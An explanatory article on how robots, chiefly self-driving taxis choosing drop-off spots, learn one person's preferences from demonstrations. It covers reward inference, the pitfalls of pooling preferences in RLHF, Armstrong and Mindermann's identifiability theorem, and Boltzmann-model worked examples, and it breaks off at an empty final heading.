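# Learning one person's preferences for robot behaviour from visual demonstrations

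## What is a robot asked to learn when someone shows it where to stop?

Preference learning from visual demonstrations is a branch of robotics that studies how a robot can learn how one particular person wants a job done, either by watching that person do it or by keeping a record while that person is at the controls. Without a score or a list of right answers, the robot has to use camera images, the path it took and sometimes a sentence of explanation to produce behaviour that suits the same person in places where nobody has shown it anything. The research covers self-driving cars, smaller mobile robots and household robot arms.

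A self-driving taxi heading to an office building can pull over at one of three places. Place A is 5 metres from the door and in the sun, place B is 25 metres from the door and in the shade, and place C is 15 metres from the door and in the sun. Dora has a heavy bag and wants to be close to the door, so she prefers A. Sam burns easily and will walk further for shade, so he prefers B. Neither is mistaken. The choice between door and shade comes from *SYNAPSE* (Modak, Patton and colleagues, 2024), which opens by asking what makes a good taxi drop-off location and observes that the answer varies from person to person.

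### The task, the preference and the record

Suppose Sam uses a joystick to drive the car to B himself. The record of that drive is a demonstration, meaning that it shows a person doing what they want, or steering the robot to do it, with no score attached. A visual demonstration consists of camera images, usually together with the path the robot took. The images needed depend on the task. Modak and colleagues recorded a sequence of images for each drive, but a single picture of the finished table was enough when they had people lay a dinner table.

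The task in the scene is to stop at the building and let the rider out, and A, B and C all accomplish it. A preference is what one person wants among several ways of accomplishing a task, so Sam's wish for B is a preference. A car that drives past the building without stopping has failed at the task, regardless of what anyone prefers. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for robot arms, likewise defines a preference as constraining how the robot reaches a goal without changing the goal.

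A reward function gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) use the usual simple form in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, where the reward is a weighted sum of a few measurable features of the outcome. Suppose the features are distance from the door and shade. Dora loses one point for every metre she has to walk and doesn't care about shade. Sam also loses one point per metre, but gains 30 if the place is shaded.

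| Place | Distance from door | Light | Dora's reward | Sam's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 m | sun | −5 | −5 |
| B | 25 m | shade | −25 | +5 |
| C | 15 m | sun | −15 | −15 |

A policy is a rule for what the robot does in each situation. Sam's could be to find the nearest free place, then take a shaded one instead if it adds less than 30 metres of walking. A robot can learn either a policy or a reward function. A policy gives the action directly, whereas with a reward function the robot still has to search for the place with the highest number. But a reward function also ranks the alternatives, so if a lorry blocks B, the robot can still tell that Sam prefers A to C. A policy that amounts to "drive to B" doesn't cover that case.

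Besides where the car stops, Sam may care about how it gets there, including how fast it approaches, how hard it brakes and how much room it leaves a cyclist. Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues (2026) call this a style in *TacStyle*, and their policy takes both the current situation and the style as inputs. A photograph of the parked car can show whether it reached B, but not whether it braked hard on the way.

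Li and colleagues make finer distinctions, using the example of a robot that has to put a mug on a table. The user may want the arm to stay clear of part of the table (a motion preference) or the handle to face outward (a skill preference). If the user is someone who protects furniture, the mug should go on a coaster (a preference that follows from a user profile). Choosing B over A is most like the coaster example, since the task is the same but the target differs. The categories are not always clearly separate, since how far from a parked bicycle the car stops is arguably a matter of both place and style.

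### Judging, showing and saying

People can convey a preference to a robot in three broad ways: by judging what it does, by showing it what to do, or by putting the preference into words. *PARAssist* (2026), a framework for robots that handle ambiguous requests, cites earlier work of each kind, which used choices between pairs of candidate drives, visual demonstrations of how to arrange objects, and written examples of where things go in a house.

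Sam could judge a stop at A by giving it two stars out of five. More often, the car displays two possible stops and Sam taps the better one. Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, assume that each user has a scoring function over the robot's movements, but that nobody can observe it and the user may be unable to put numbers on it. Their users looked at a ranked list of movements on a touch screen and tapped one they thought was better than the top-ranked one.

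A tap is easy to give, but Bıyık and colleagues point out that a comparison between two options yields at most one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. Two taps are enough to find Sam's favourite among three places. The robot needs many more if it has a whole street to choose from and must also learn Sam's preferences for speed and braking. It can easily waste questions, and Bıyık and colleagues give the example of asking whether you would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour.

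A demonstration conveys more at once than a choice between two options. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, called the choice set. When Sam taps one of two stops on a screen, the choice set is those two stops. When he drives to B, it is every path he could have driven, so the drive is evidence that he prefers that path to all the others. But the demonstration doesn't record which paths were available. If a delivery van was blocking A, Sam's drive reveals much less about how he compares A with B, and a robot that wrongly counts A among his options will draw the wrong conclusion.

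Demonstrating also takes effort and some skill. Jain and colleagues note that to demonstrate a movement on a many-jointed arm, a person has to supply the configuration of the whole arm at every moment, so they let users make slight improvements to a poor movement instead. Controlling a car with a joystick takes less effort and skill, so stopping places are probably one of the easier cases for learning from demonstrations.

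Words are the quickest of the three. "Drop me in the shade" takes two seconds to say and tells the robot which feature matters, which it would have to guess from a tap or a drive. But words convey quantities poorly. No one could work out an exact force from Robledo and colleagues' instruction "apply a bit more pressure than before", or an exact distance from "close to the door". Modak and colleagues therefore ask each person for both a drive and a reason in ordinary language, and take the numbers from the drive.

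### What the missing score would have contained

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a robot receives a numerical reward for its actions and learns to earn more of it. The record of Sam's drive contains only the route and the stopping place, with no reward, so the robot isn't told how good B was, how bad A would have been, or whether Sam chose B for the shade or the quiet.

In the table, Sam's bonus for shade is 30, but any bonus above 20 also makes B the best of the three places. A reward function that ignores shade and gives a point for every metre away from the door does the same. A reward function that gives every place zero also makes B optimal, though trivially, because all three places then tie. At the start of the field, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes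 the same observed behaviour optimal. A second drive on a different street would shrink the set, but usually not to a single reward function.

### Why not use the method that trains chatbots?

Chatbot developers also need to learn what people want without asking them to write it down, and they have a working method. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers fit a reward model to these picks and then train the chatbot to score highly on it. In the standard version the reward model r relates to the picks by

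P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = σ(r(answer 1) − r(answer 2)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give each option an even chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises that chance to about 88 per cent. The formula uses the same r for everyone. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the method, states the assumption that all annotators share the same underlying preference mechanism.

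Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that training on pooled preferences serves a hypothetical "average user" who may not exist. If 60 per cent of annotators like direct answers and 40 per cent like careful caveats, the chatbot learns to be direct, which does not suit the 40 per cent.

Averaging two people's preferences can produce different results depending on the method. A model that predicts stopping distance from equal numbers of Dora's and Sam's drives, and minimises its squared error, will predict 15 metres. That is place C, which neither of them would choose. Pooling comparisons causes a different problem. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the standard method, given unlimited data and randomly drawn pairs, ranks options by their Borda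 count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. If 60 per cent of riders are like Dora and 40 per cent are like Sam, everybody prefers A to C and 60 per cent prefer A to B, so A wins 80 per cent of its comparisons. B wins 40 per cent and C wins 30 per cent. The car therefore always stops at A, even for the 40 per cent of riders who prefer B.

In that analysis, a comparison records which option a person prefers but not by how much, so a majority with a mild preference can outweigh a minority with much at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This benefits most users slightly but seriously harms those who needed the money.

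A might be a good answer for a car that should be tolerable to most passengers, but learning one person's preferences is a different problem. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on human-robot interaction, reserves the word "personalisation" for systems that model a specific individual instead of a generic or population-level profile.

The obvious solution is to fit r to Sam's choices alone, but one person supplies too little data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes 40 million preference pairs, 26 million of them curated, for training general reward models. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) recommends its dataset for work on personalisation because it has so much data from each annotator, and the median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM, a similar dataset. A conversation can include several comparisons, so conversations and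 preference pairs are different units, but the gap would still be enormous after any conversion.

Modak and colleagues go too far in concluding that preference learning with neural networks or latent reward models works only for preferences that are consistent across a large population. Sam's taste in stopping places may come down to a couple of weights, whereas a chatbot's reward model has to cover every topic people type about. Other people's data can also be used without averaging over them. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, agree that a separate model for each user overfits a handful of comparisons and that a single shared model misses the individual. They instead learn a common starting point from many users, then adjust a small set of weights for each new one. The objection from Modak and colleagues does hold against simply pooling everyone's data and against training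 from scratch for each new person.

### From expert drivers to "preferential concepts"

The oldest approach to demonstrations is imitation, which fits a policy directly to the recorded actions. Around 2000, Ng and Russell proposed inferring the reward function behind the observed behaviour, an approach that became inverse reinforcement learning. In 2004, Abbeel and Ng developed it in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for tasks such as driving, where an expert can perform well but would struggle to write down how to weigh competing considerations. A few years later, *Apprenticeship Learning for Motion Planning with Application to Parking Lot Navigation* used a few demonstrated paths to set those weights for a robotic car in a parking lot.

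The person in these studies was an expert, and the aim was mostly to spare engineers a tedious job. *Learning Autonomous Driving Styles and Maneuvers from Expert Demonstration*, from Carnegie Mellon University in the early 2010s, still had that aim. It lets an expert drive the vehicle so that the system can configure itself, instead of tuning the settings by hand. The preferences were personal in the sense that they were the driver's own. Over the decade, attention moved to the people who would live with the robots. Jain and colleagues stated that preferences over a robot's movements may be common to all users or may vary between them, and they built their system for non-experts who never demonstrate the ideal movement.

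In 2024, Sadanand Modak, Noah Patton, Isil Dillig and Joydeep Biswas, at the University of Texas at Austin, named what the robot has to learn a "preferential concept", meaning one whose correct application depends on the person, such as "good place to pull over". Observers are expected to agree on how to apply a "factual concept", such as "red door". They published the work in April 2025 in the AI alignment track of the proceedings of AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference.

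The name marks a change in the problem, because the robot now has to learn which features matter as well as how much each one matters. Bıyık and colleagues had assumed that the robot already has the right features and needs to learn only their weights. But Dora's idea of a good stop depends on doors, Sam's depends on shade, and a third rider's might depend on something no engineer thought to measure.

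This is still hard for current systems. In October 2026, Li and colleagues tested vision-language-action models, which are large pretrained models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. The models had trouble following a stated preference without further training. With demonstrations, they could learn individual preferences, but they still had difficulty applying them in new situations. Li and colleagues described every preference in words and left out signals other than language, so a model never had to work out a preference like Sam's from his driving alone.

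## How does learning a preference differ from learning a physical fact?

Modak and colleagues give several reasons, some more convincing than others, why a preferential concept such as "good place to pull over" is harder to learn than a factual one such as "red door". There is no shared truth to check a robot's answers against, and one person can give only a few examples. People also build the concept from different auxiliary concepts (simpler ones, such as being near a door or in the shade), and they may mean different distances by the same word, such as "close".

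### Testing the differences

Anyone with a tape measure can check whether a stopping place is 8 metres from a door, and two people who get different results can measure again. To find out whether 8 metres is close enough for Dora, somebody has to ask her or watch what she does, and she may not have an answer ready. Modak and colleagues point out that people find it hard to define a preference all at once and tend to build it up as they meet examples.

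*Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu, 2025) describes a system that learned factual concepts such as colours and shapes from pictures of simple objects, paired with questions and answers. Using a tenth of the training data in CLEVR, a standard collection of such pictures, it answered 98.9 per cent of the test questions correctly. That tenth still contained thousands of pictures, whereas Modak and colleagues had 29 drives from which to learn where to pull over in an emergency. Examples of physical facts can also be scarce. A robot might, for example, have only one photograph of a rare breed of dog. But anybody's photograph of the breed would do as a second example, while a drive by Dora could teach the robot something false about Sam's preferences.

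A concept is preferential when people can reach different answers and all be right, not simply when they use different auxiliary concepts. Dora looks for doors and Sam looks for shade, so they end up at different places, and both are right. The main entrance of an office is not preferential in this sense, because a visitor who recognises it by its revolving door and another who recognises it by the sign above it both point to the same entrance.

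A designer can define "close" by picking a number. *IDEALI* (2022), which describes a system that tells people where connected devices are, sets "very close" at 0.3 metres, "near" at 0.6 and "in the vicinity" at 1.2. It calls these values arbitrary and compares them with people's own answers. A taxi would need larger numbers, but changing the scale wouldn't settle what counts as close, because two riders looking at the same door on the same street can still choose different distances.

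### When people disagree

If nine out of ten people looking at a photograph judge that place A is within 10 metres of the door, the tenth is probably wrong, and it makes sense to go with the majority. But when riders disagree about where to stop, going with the majority discards Sam's answer, just as pooling everyone's comparisons did.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, call the first kind of disagreement noise and the second kind signal. They place labelling tasks on a scale from objective to subjective. Counting how often a name occurs in a document has one right answer, identifying what a picture shows allows some ambiguity, and judging whether a remark is sexist depends on the labeller's own background and beliefs. Judging where a robot should stop belongs at the subjective end of the scale.

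Researchers can force labellers to agree, but the resulting labels may be useless. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of UCLA researchers who pushed their labellers so hard to agree about television violence that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Similarly, if labellers were told to mark every place within 10 metres of a door, they would agree closely about stopping places, but their labels would show nothing about Sam's preferences.

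Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, put the same point into a formula. They write the label that person i gives to item j on occasion t as

Y_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

where μ_j is the true answer, β_j is the error that comes from a difficult item, ρ_i is the labeller's steady tendency and σ_ijt is a momentary slip. If a tree hides the door, that affects β. If Sam rates shaded places highly every time, that goes into ρ and counts as an error. Chew and colleagues then extend the model to tasks in which the true answer may differ from person to person. On that version Sam's steady tendency is part of the truth about Sam. The slip is noise either way, since Sam may take the wrong turning because his phone rings, and separating slips from tastes requires repeated answers from the same person.

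By August 2026, *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) described treating annotators' disagreement as signal in subjective tasks as an established practice. Some tasks are not clearly subjective or objective, though. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) mentions that researchers consider marking out regions in medical images partly subjective, even though a scan shows a physical object.

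### The distance and the limit

Calling somewhere a "good place to stop" involves both a factual judgement and a personal one. Suppose Dora's car finds a free place 8 metres from a door, and Dora is willing to walk up to 10 metres. The car can be wrong about the distance, which is a fact about the street, or about the limit, which is a fact about what suits Dora.

| Case | Distance the car measures | Limit the car has learned | What the car does |
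|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 8 m | 10 m | stops |
| Distance wrong | 12 m | 10 m | drives on |
| Limit wrong | 8 m | 6 m | drives on |
| Both wrong | 12 m | 15 m | stops |

The two middle rows look the same to Dora because her car passes a good place in both. But retraining the car on her preferences won't help if the camera is at fault, and a better camera won't help if the car has learned the wrong limit.

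The error in the last row is harder to notice. A camera that overestimates every distance by half will also do so while Dora is demonstrating, so the car learns her 10-metre limit as 15 metres. The two errors cancel out until someone fits a better camera, and then the car starts dropping her off 14 metres from the door.

Modak and colleagues' experiments contain errors of both kinds. They scored programs for emergency stops by mean intersection over union (IoU), which divides the overlap between the region a program marks and the labelled region by the total area the two cover. The full system scored 76 per cent. It scored 73 per cent with a different object detector, which affects the factual part, and 64 per cent when it couldn't ask what the user meant by words such as "close" and had to guess from the word alone. A low score doesn't show which part has failed, but the method produces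 a readable program, so an engineer can check the measured distance and the learned limit separately.

Describing the preference to a model is not enough either. Modak and colleagues described the learned preference in words to GPT-4V, an early vision-language model (a model that takes images and text and answers in text). In an area outside the training data, this raised its score only from 30 to 34 per cent. The most likely explanation is that the model couldn't locate the relevant things in the picture, although it also answered on a coarse grid and is now well out of date.

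### Is it a different kind of truth?

Factual words can be vague too. A rust-coloured door is a borderline case of "red door", and "near" has no fixed meaning on a map. *Geo-referencing Place from Everyday Natural Language Descriptions* (2017) makes the distance that counts as "near" grow with the size of the landmark and of the surrounding area. Language models shift the boundary for a worse reason, the format of the question. In *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026), most models put the limit of "close" far below the median distance between places in the UK when they answered yes-or-no questions, but all of them put it at 92 to 94 per cent of the median when they had to choose among three named places.

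Vagueness is a different problem from dependence on the person, though the objection is right that the boundary between the two kinds of concept is blurred. A city can decide that "near the station" means within 500 metres, which is a bit arbitrary but acceptable to everyone. But a convention that "close enough" means 15 metres would not help Dora, who would still have to carry the bag.

A more serious objection is that "Sam prefers shade" is itself a fact about Sam. It is true or false regardless of what Dora thinks of shade, and a robot that believes the opposite is mistaken. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) likewise treats values (or desires or preferences) as psychological facts.

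Whether somewhere is a "good place to pull over" seems to have a right answer once we specify whose preference is in question. Many factual terms also depend on something unstated. Whether a bicycle is left of a lorry depends on where the observer is standing, but that doesn't make "left" a matter of taste. A robot can see where an observer is standing, but it can't see how much Sam minds the sun. It has to infer that from a handful of things he does and says, and it can't assume he shares other people's preferences.

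Once we specify whose preference we mean, a claim about it is true or false in nearly the same way as a claim about a physical fact. The two differ mainly in the evidence available, and therefore in the methods that can use it. Recording more of a person's behaviour won't always show what they want, because even a complete record can fit several different preferences.

### Wants and ways of choosing

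Suppose a robot has watched Dora for so long that it knows what she would do in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the robot still couldn't work out what she wants from that knowledge alone.

A person's behaviour depends on what they want and how they act on it. Armstrong and Mindermann represent the wants as a reward function R and the way of acting as a planner p, which takes in a reward function and produces a policy. The planner contains all of the person's good sense, biases and blunders. A pair (p, R) fits a person whose policy is π if p(R) = π. They prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p makes the pair fit, because p can ignore the reward function and always produce π.

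Dora stops at A, the place nearest the door, and not at B or C. At least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | Value of A, B and C to Dora | How she chooses | Where she stops | Where a car serving those values would stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants to be near the door and chooses well | −5, −25, −15 | takes the highest | A | A |
| She wants to be far from the door and chooses badly | +5, +25, +15 | takes the lowest | A | B |
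| She doesn't care and acts from habit | 0, 0, 0 | goes to A regardless | A | anywhere |

The middle explanation is absurd, but nothing in Dora's behaviour contradicts it, and a car that acted on it would take her to the place she likes least. A real habit of going to A might become apparent when she visits another street. But the habit in the theorem covers every street, so it amounts to a rule such as "pull up at the nearest door", which she follows without caring about the result.

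When several reward functions fit the choices of someone who chooses perfectly, seeing that person's choices on more streets can rule some of them out. More streets don't help here, because the robot already knows what Dora would do on all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the robot does, there is some reward function for which its loss is at least half of the worst possible loss. The theorem gives no grounds for excluding that function.

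The same action can be rational under opposite preferences. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker hand. She may want his money and believe that she has the better cards. Or she may want Bob himself, and call because his confidence has convinced her that he will win and be flattered. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, because one rewards Alice for winning and the other for losing.

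### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation that fits, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it.

The shortest program that reproduces Dora's behaviour needs only a few extra lines to become an explanation in which she has no wants and just behaves that way. A few different lines turn it into one in which all she wants is to do whatever she does, and she succeeds perfectly. These empty explanations are therefore always close to the shortest possible. The reversed explanation is barely longer than the sensible one, because it only adds a minus sign in front of all her values and another in front of her way of choosing, which leaves the behaviour the same. This assumes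 a reasonable programming language, since somebody could design one in which the right explanation is the shortest.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is much longer than the empty ones, because it has to specify the mistakes people make. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human wants and biases would have to state when this effect occurs and how large it is.

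That part of the case is an argument that ends in a conjecture, and it is easier to answer than the problem of the two minus signs. A complicated explanation can still be the shortest way to produce complicated behaviour. If Dora's behaviour comes from a flawed planner acting on her wants, the shortest program that reproduces it may well contain both the wants and the planner.

Choosing the simplest explanation works better for physical regularities than for preferences. Suppose the car is learning how far it slides on a wet road. A smooth rule relating speed to distance fits the data, but so does a list of past slides with arbitrary numbers for every untried speed. They give different predictions for the next slide. The simple rule usually predicts better, and if it is wrong, the next measurement will show the error. Simplicity can also help predict where Dora will stop next. It fails only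 when the robot tries to divide her behaviour into wants and mistakes, because all the divisions give the same predictions, so no later drive can correct a bad choice.

If everyone swapped the names "positive" and "negative" for electric charge, every prediction would stay the same, so nobody would need to know which naming was right. The sign of Dora's preference does matter, because it determines whether the car stops at A or at B.

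### What the robot has to assume about people

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to them too, people must share assumptions they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and most replies to the theorem propose which ones to make.

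The usual assumption is that people choose roughly well. In the Boltzmann model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to the power of its value, so better options are more likely but mistakes happen. This rules out both the reversed Dora and the indifferent Dora in the table, and it makes her mistakes useful as evidence of her preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) compares the Boltzmann model with the weaker assumption that a person is learning and will, in the long run, do about as well as the best option allows. An observer who makes only the weaker assumption can generally find out only which action the person prefers in each situation, while one who assumes the Boltzmann model can also bound the error in their estimate of the whole reward function. That bound depends on how often the person visits each situation.

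Real mistakes aren't random. If Dora keeps stopping at a poor place because she misreads the same sign, the Boltzmann model counts each stop as further evidence that she likes it there. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman therefore built particular flaws into the model, including inconsistency over time. They compared its inferences with those of human judges, who seemed to reason similarly. When the judges inferred what an agent really preferred, they considered how it planned around temptation, even though they had seen it choose a doughnut shop more often. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) is part of an attempt to learn the flaws from data. Armstrong and Mindermann call an early version promising, but it too began by assuming that people are roughly rational.

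The robot also needs assumptions about what people believe. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies off a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. If the robot already knows that he hates anchovies, a mistake becomes the better explanation. Economists have the same problem, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Choices alone don't determine both what people want and what they expect to happen, but knowing one makes it easier to infer the other. For instance, a researcher can assume that a player serving in a match wants to win, and use the serves to study the player's beliefs.

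De Font-Reaulx adds that wants explain other wants. If Sam wants shade because he burns easily, he probably won't care about it at night. A robot that knows the reason can predict this without ever observing him after dark.

Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, considers labelling a few examples of biases and preferences by hand. In the optimistic case, these labels let a learning system make sense of everything people have written about psychology. In the pessimistic case, biases and preferences are too hard to tell apart from a few examples. For instance, paying more for chocolate because of an irrelevant number is formally very similar to having a taste for chocolate. Nobody has shown which case is closer to the truth. For preferences about where a robot stops, the optimistic case seems more likely, because the things a person might want are fairly ordinary.

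Two replies from October 2026 examine what a robot can gain by doing more than watching. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a user who learns by trying several options but misperceives the results. Suppose one stop is pleasant on 80 per cent of visits and another on 40 per cent, and a rider notices only half of the pleasant visits. To this rider, the rates seem to be 40 and 20 per cent. A rider who perceives accurately and uses the same rule for choosing will produce exactly the same pattern of stops on a street where those are the true rates, so no amount of watching can tell the two riders apart.

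Biechy and colleagues show that intervening can expose a different bias, in which people discount bad experiences at places they already favour. If the observer makes a favourite option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user gives it up and a biased one keeps going back. This test can't identify the rider who overlooks half of the pleasant visits, because that rider notices every failure. It also doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, whose observer already knows how the person would react to any intervention. The test works because Biechy and colleagues assume the user is one of two kinds, both of whom try to pick the best option.

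The other reply concerns what an archive of someone's past can reveal. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that if two possible people would leave the same record but want different things, any method that uses only the record will be wrong about at least one of them at least half the time. Avoiding this requires a reliable statement from the person, an intervention, or a good reason to exclude one of the two possibilities.

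*The Specification Trap* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that more behavioural data can't show whether a choice expresses a deep commitment, a whim, conformity or a misunderstanding, because facts about what people choose never establish what they ought to choose. This goes too far for a taxi, because Dora's car only has to learn what she wants, not what she ought to want, and she can tell it what she wants.

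Modak and colleagues ask for a spoken reason along with each drive, which gives the robot a statement of this kind. But speech is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to it, and taking Dora at her word is a further assumption. That assumption isn't always safe, because even the order of survey questions can change what people report about their values. Still, there seems to be little to gain from doubting someone who is explaining why she wants to get out near the door with a heavy bag.

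## What does a demonstration reveal when nobody attaches a reward to it?

A robot can infer a reward that would explain a recorded drive, even if the recording doesn't include one. Suppose a rider passes two sunny parking spots and parks in the shade. If the car assumes that people choose roughly well, it can conclude that shade is probably worth something to this rider.

### Copying a drive or explaining it

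The car could also copy the driver without using a reward. In behavioural cloning, engineers pair each recorded camera image with the driver's action at that moment and train a network to predict the action from the image.

When a cloned policy makes a slight steering error, the car leaves the demonstrated path. The next image then differs a little from the training images, so the next prediction is a little worse, and the errors can build up. In *DIP-RL*, Novoseller, Goecks and colleagues (2023) identify this distribution drift as the weakness of behavioural cloning over longer stretches.

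The network may also park in the wrong place on a new street, for a different reason. If Sam's drives always ended just past a bus stop because the trees began there, the network may have learned to park after bus stops. *An Incremental Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Motion Planning* (Avaei, van der Spaa and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point about robot arms. Some methods store a demonstrated movement and can adapt it a little, but they don't record why the person moved that way, so the preference doesn't carry over to a new scene.

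Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the reason instead. If the car infers a reward that depends on shade, bus stops no longer matter when it searches a new street. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes an experiment with a simulated four-legged robot. One program learned to match an expert's behaviour, and another recovered a reward meant to apply regardless of what the robot's body could do. When the experimenters disabled two of the legs, the first program failed completely, while the second developed a crawling gait.

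The inferred reward can still be wrong. If Sam really wants quiet and the car measures only shade, it will take him to a shaded place even if that place is beside a building site. An inferred reward can also simply copy the behaviour. The same survey gives the example of scoring every action by the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This reward fits the behaviour perfectly but contains no information about the behaviour's purpose. Restricting the reward to features like distance and shade, which mean the same everywhere, lets it carry over to a new street. On one familiar street with plenty of recorded drives, cloning is probably good enough, and nobody has to decide which features to measure.

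### One stop, two explanations

A new rider takes the joystick on the street with places A (5 metres from the door, in the sun), B (25 metres, in the shade) and C (15 metres, in the sun). To keep the arithmetic short, the car considers only two possible preferences, both simpler than Dora's and Sam's. Under "door", a place is worth minus a tenth of its distance from the door in metres. Under "shade", a place is worth 2 if it is shaded and 0 if it isn't.

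To connect what people value with what they do, the car can use the Boltzmann model, also called the noisy-choice model, with a number β added:

P(option | preference) = exp(β × value of the option) / sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

β measures how reliably the person picks what they value. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always take the best option. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming as little as possible about a person who settles for an option that is good enough on average. A lower β describes someone who settles for less.

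With β = 1 and all three places free, the probabilities are as follows.

| Place | Value under "door" | Chance of stopping there | Value under "shade" | Chance of stopping there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | 66.5% | 0 | 10.7% |
| B | −2.5 | 9.0% | 2 | 78.7% |
| C | −1.5 | 24.5% | 0 | 10.7% |

The rider stops at A. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability that each preference had before the drive by the chance of seeing this stop under that preference, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the car began with even odds,

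P(door | A) = (0.5 × 0.665) / (0.5 × 0.665 + 0.5 × 0.107) ≈ 0.86

So one stop, with no score attached, has raised the probability that the rider wants the door from 50 to 86 per cent. A stop at C would have raised it to 70 per cent, even though C isn't the best place under either preference, because a rider who wants the door is more likely to stop there than one who wants shade.

### Was B free?

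If a van were blocking B, only A and C would be available. A rider who wants to be near the door would then pick A 73.1 per cent of the time, while one who wants shade would pick it half the time, because A and C are equally sunny. The same stop at A now raises the probability that the rider wants to be near the door to only 0.731 / (0.731 + 0.5), or about 59 per cent.

A car that did not account for the van would assign "door" a probability of 86 per cent when it should assign 59 per cent. The car therefore needs information about which options were available, as well as which one the person chose. If it can't determine whether B was free and treats the two cases as equally likely, it should average the probabilities over both cases, which gives about 70 per cent for "door".

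A video of a demonstration may show the person's surroundings, but it can't show whether they noticed a particular alternative. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they notice only its flashy packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, fuller packet next to it concludes that they prefer to pay more for fewer peanuts.

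Freedman and colleagues tested mistakes about which options a person had, using simulated people in small grid worlds that a robot had to cross and where it might meet lava. They measured regret, the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. The median regret was zero for every kind of mistake, since a somewhat wrong belief often leads to the same action. But the average regret was 0.23 when the robot counted all the person's real options plus some the person didn't have, including the best option overall. When the robot also missed some of the real options, the average rose to 2.06, and the worst case reached 24.7.

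In the worst cases the robot inferred the opposite of the truth. The same can happen on the street. Dora finds A blocked and takes C because the only other free place is 60 metres away. If the car records A as free and has no record of the distant place, she appears to have chosen 15 metres over 5, and the car would naturally infer that she likes to walk.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err towards assuming too many options. That is reasonable advice for avoiding the worst cases, but the van can still mislead the car. Wrongly counting B as free happens to move the car's guess towards the truth if the rider wants the door, and moves it away if the rider wants shade. Their other suggestion, to check the options with the person when the choice looks odd, seems better for a taxi.

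### How reliable is the rider?

The value β = 1 was also an assumption. Changing it changes how much the car learns from the same stop at A.

| β | "Door" if B was free | "Door" if B was occupied |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 55% |
| 1 | 86% | 59% |
| 2 | 98% | 64% |
| very large | nearly 100% | 67% |

If the rider fumbles with the joystick and β is really 0.5, a car that assumes β is 2 will assign a probability of 98 per cent when the evidence justifies only 70. The right-hand column never gets above two thirds, because even a rider who never makes mistakes would stop at A half the time if they wanted shade and couldn't have it.

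A car can try to learn β along with the preference. A rider who makes different choices on nearly identical streets is probably unreliable, though one stop can't show this. In *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020) estimated the preferences of simulated people along with their varying levels of skill. Their error measures were on average about a hundred times smaller than when the robot started from incorrect assumptions about preferences and skill. The comparison favours the method, because a robot with fixed assumptions could happen to have the right ones, but it does show that wrong assumptions can greatly increase error.

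### Which street should come next?

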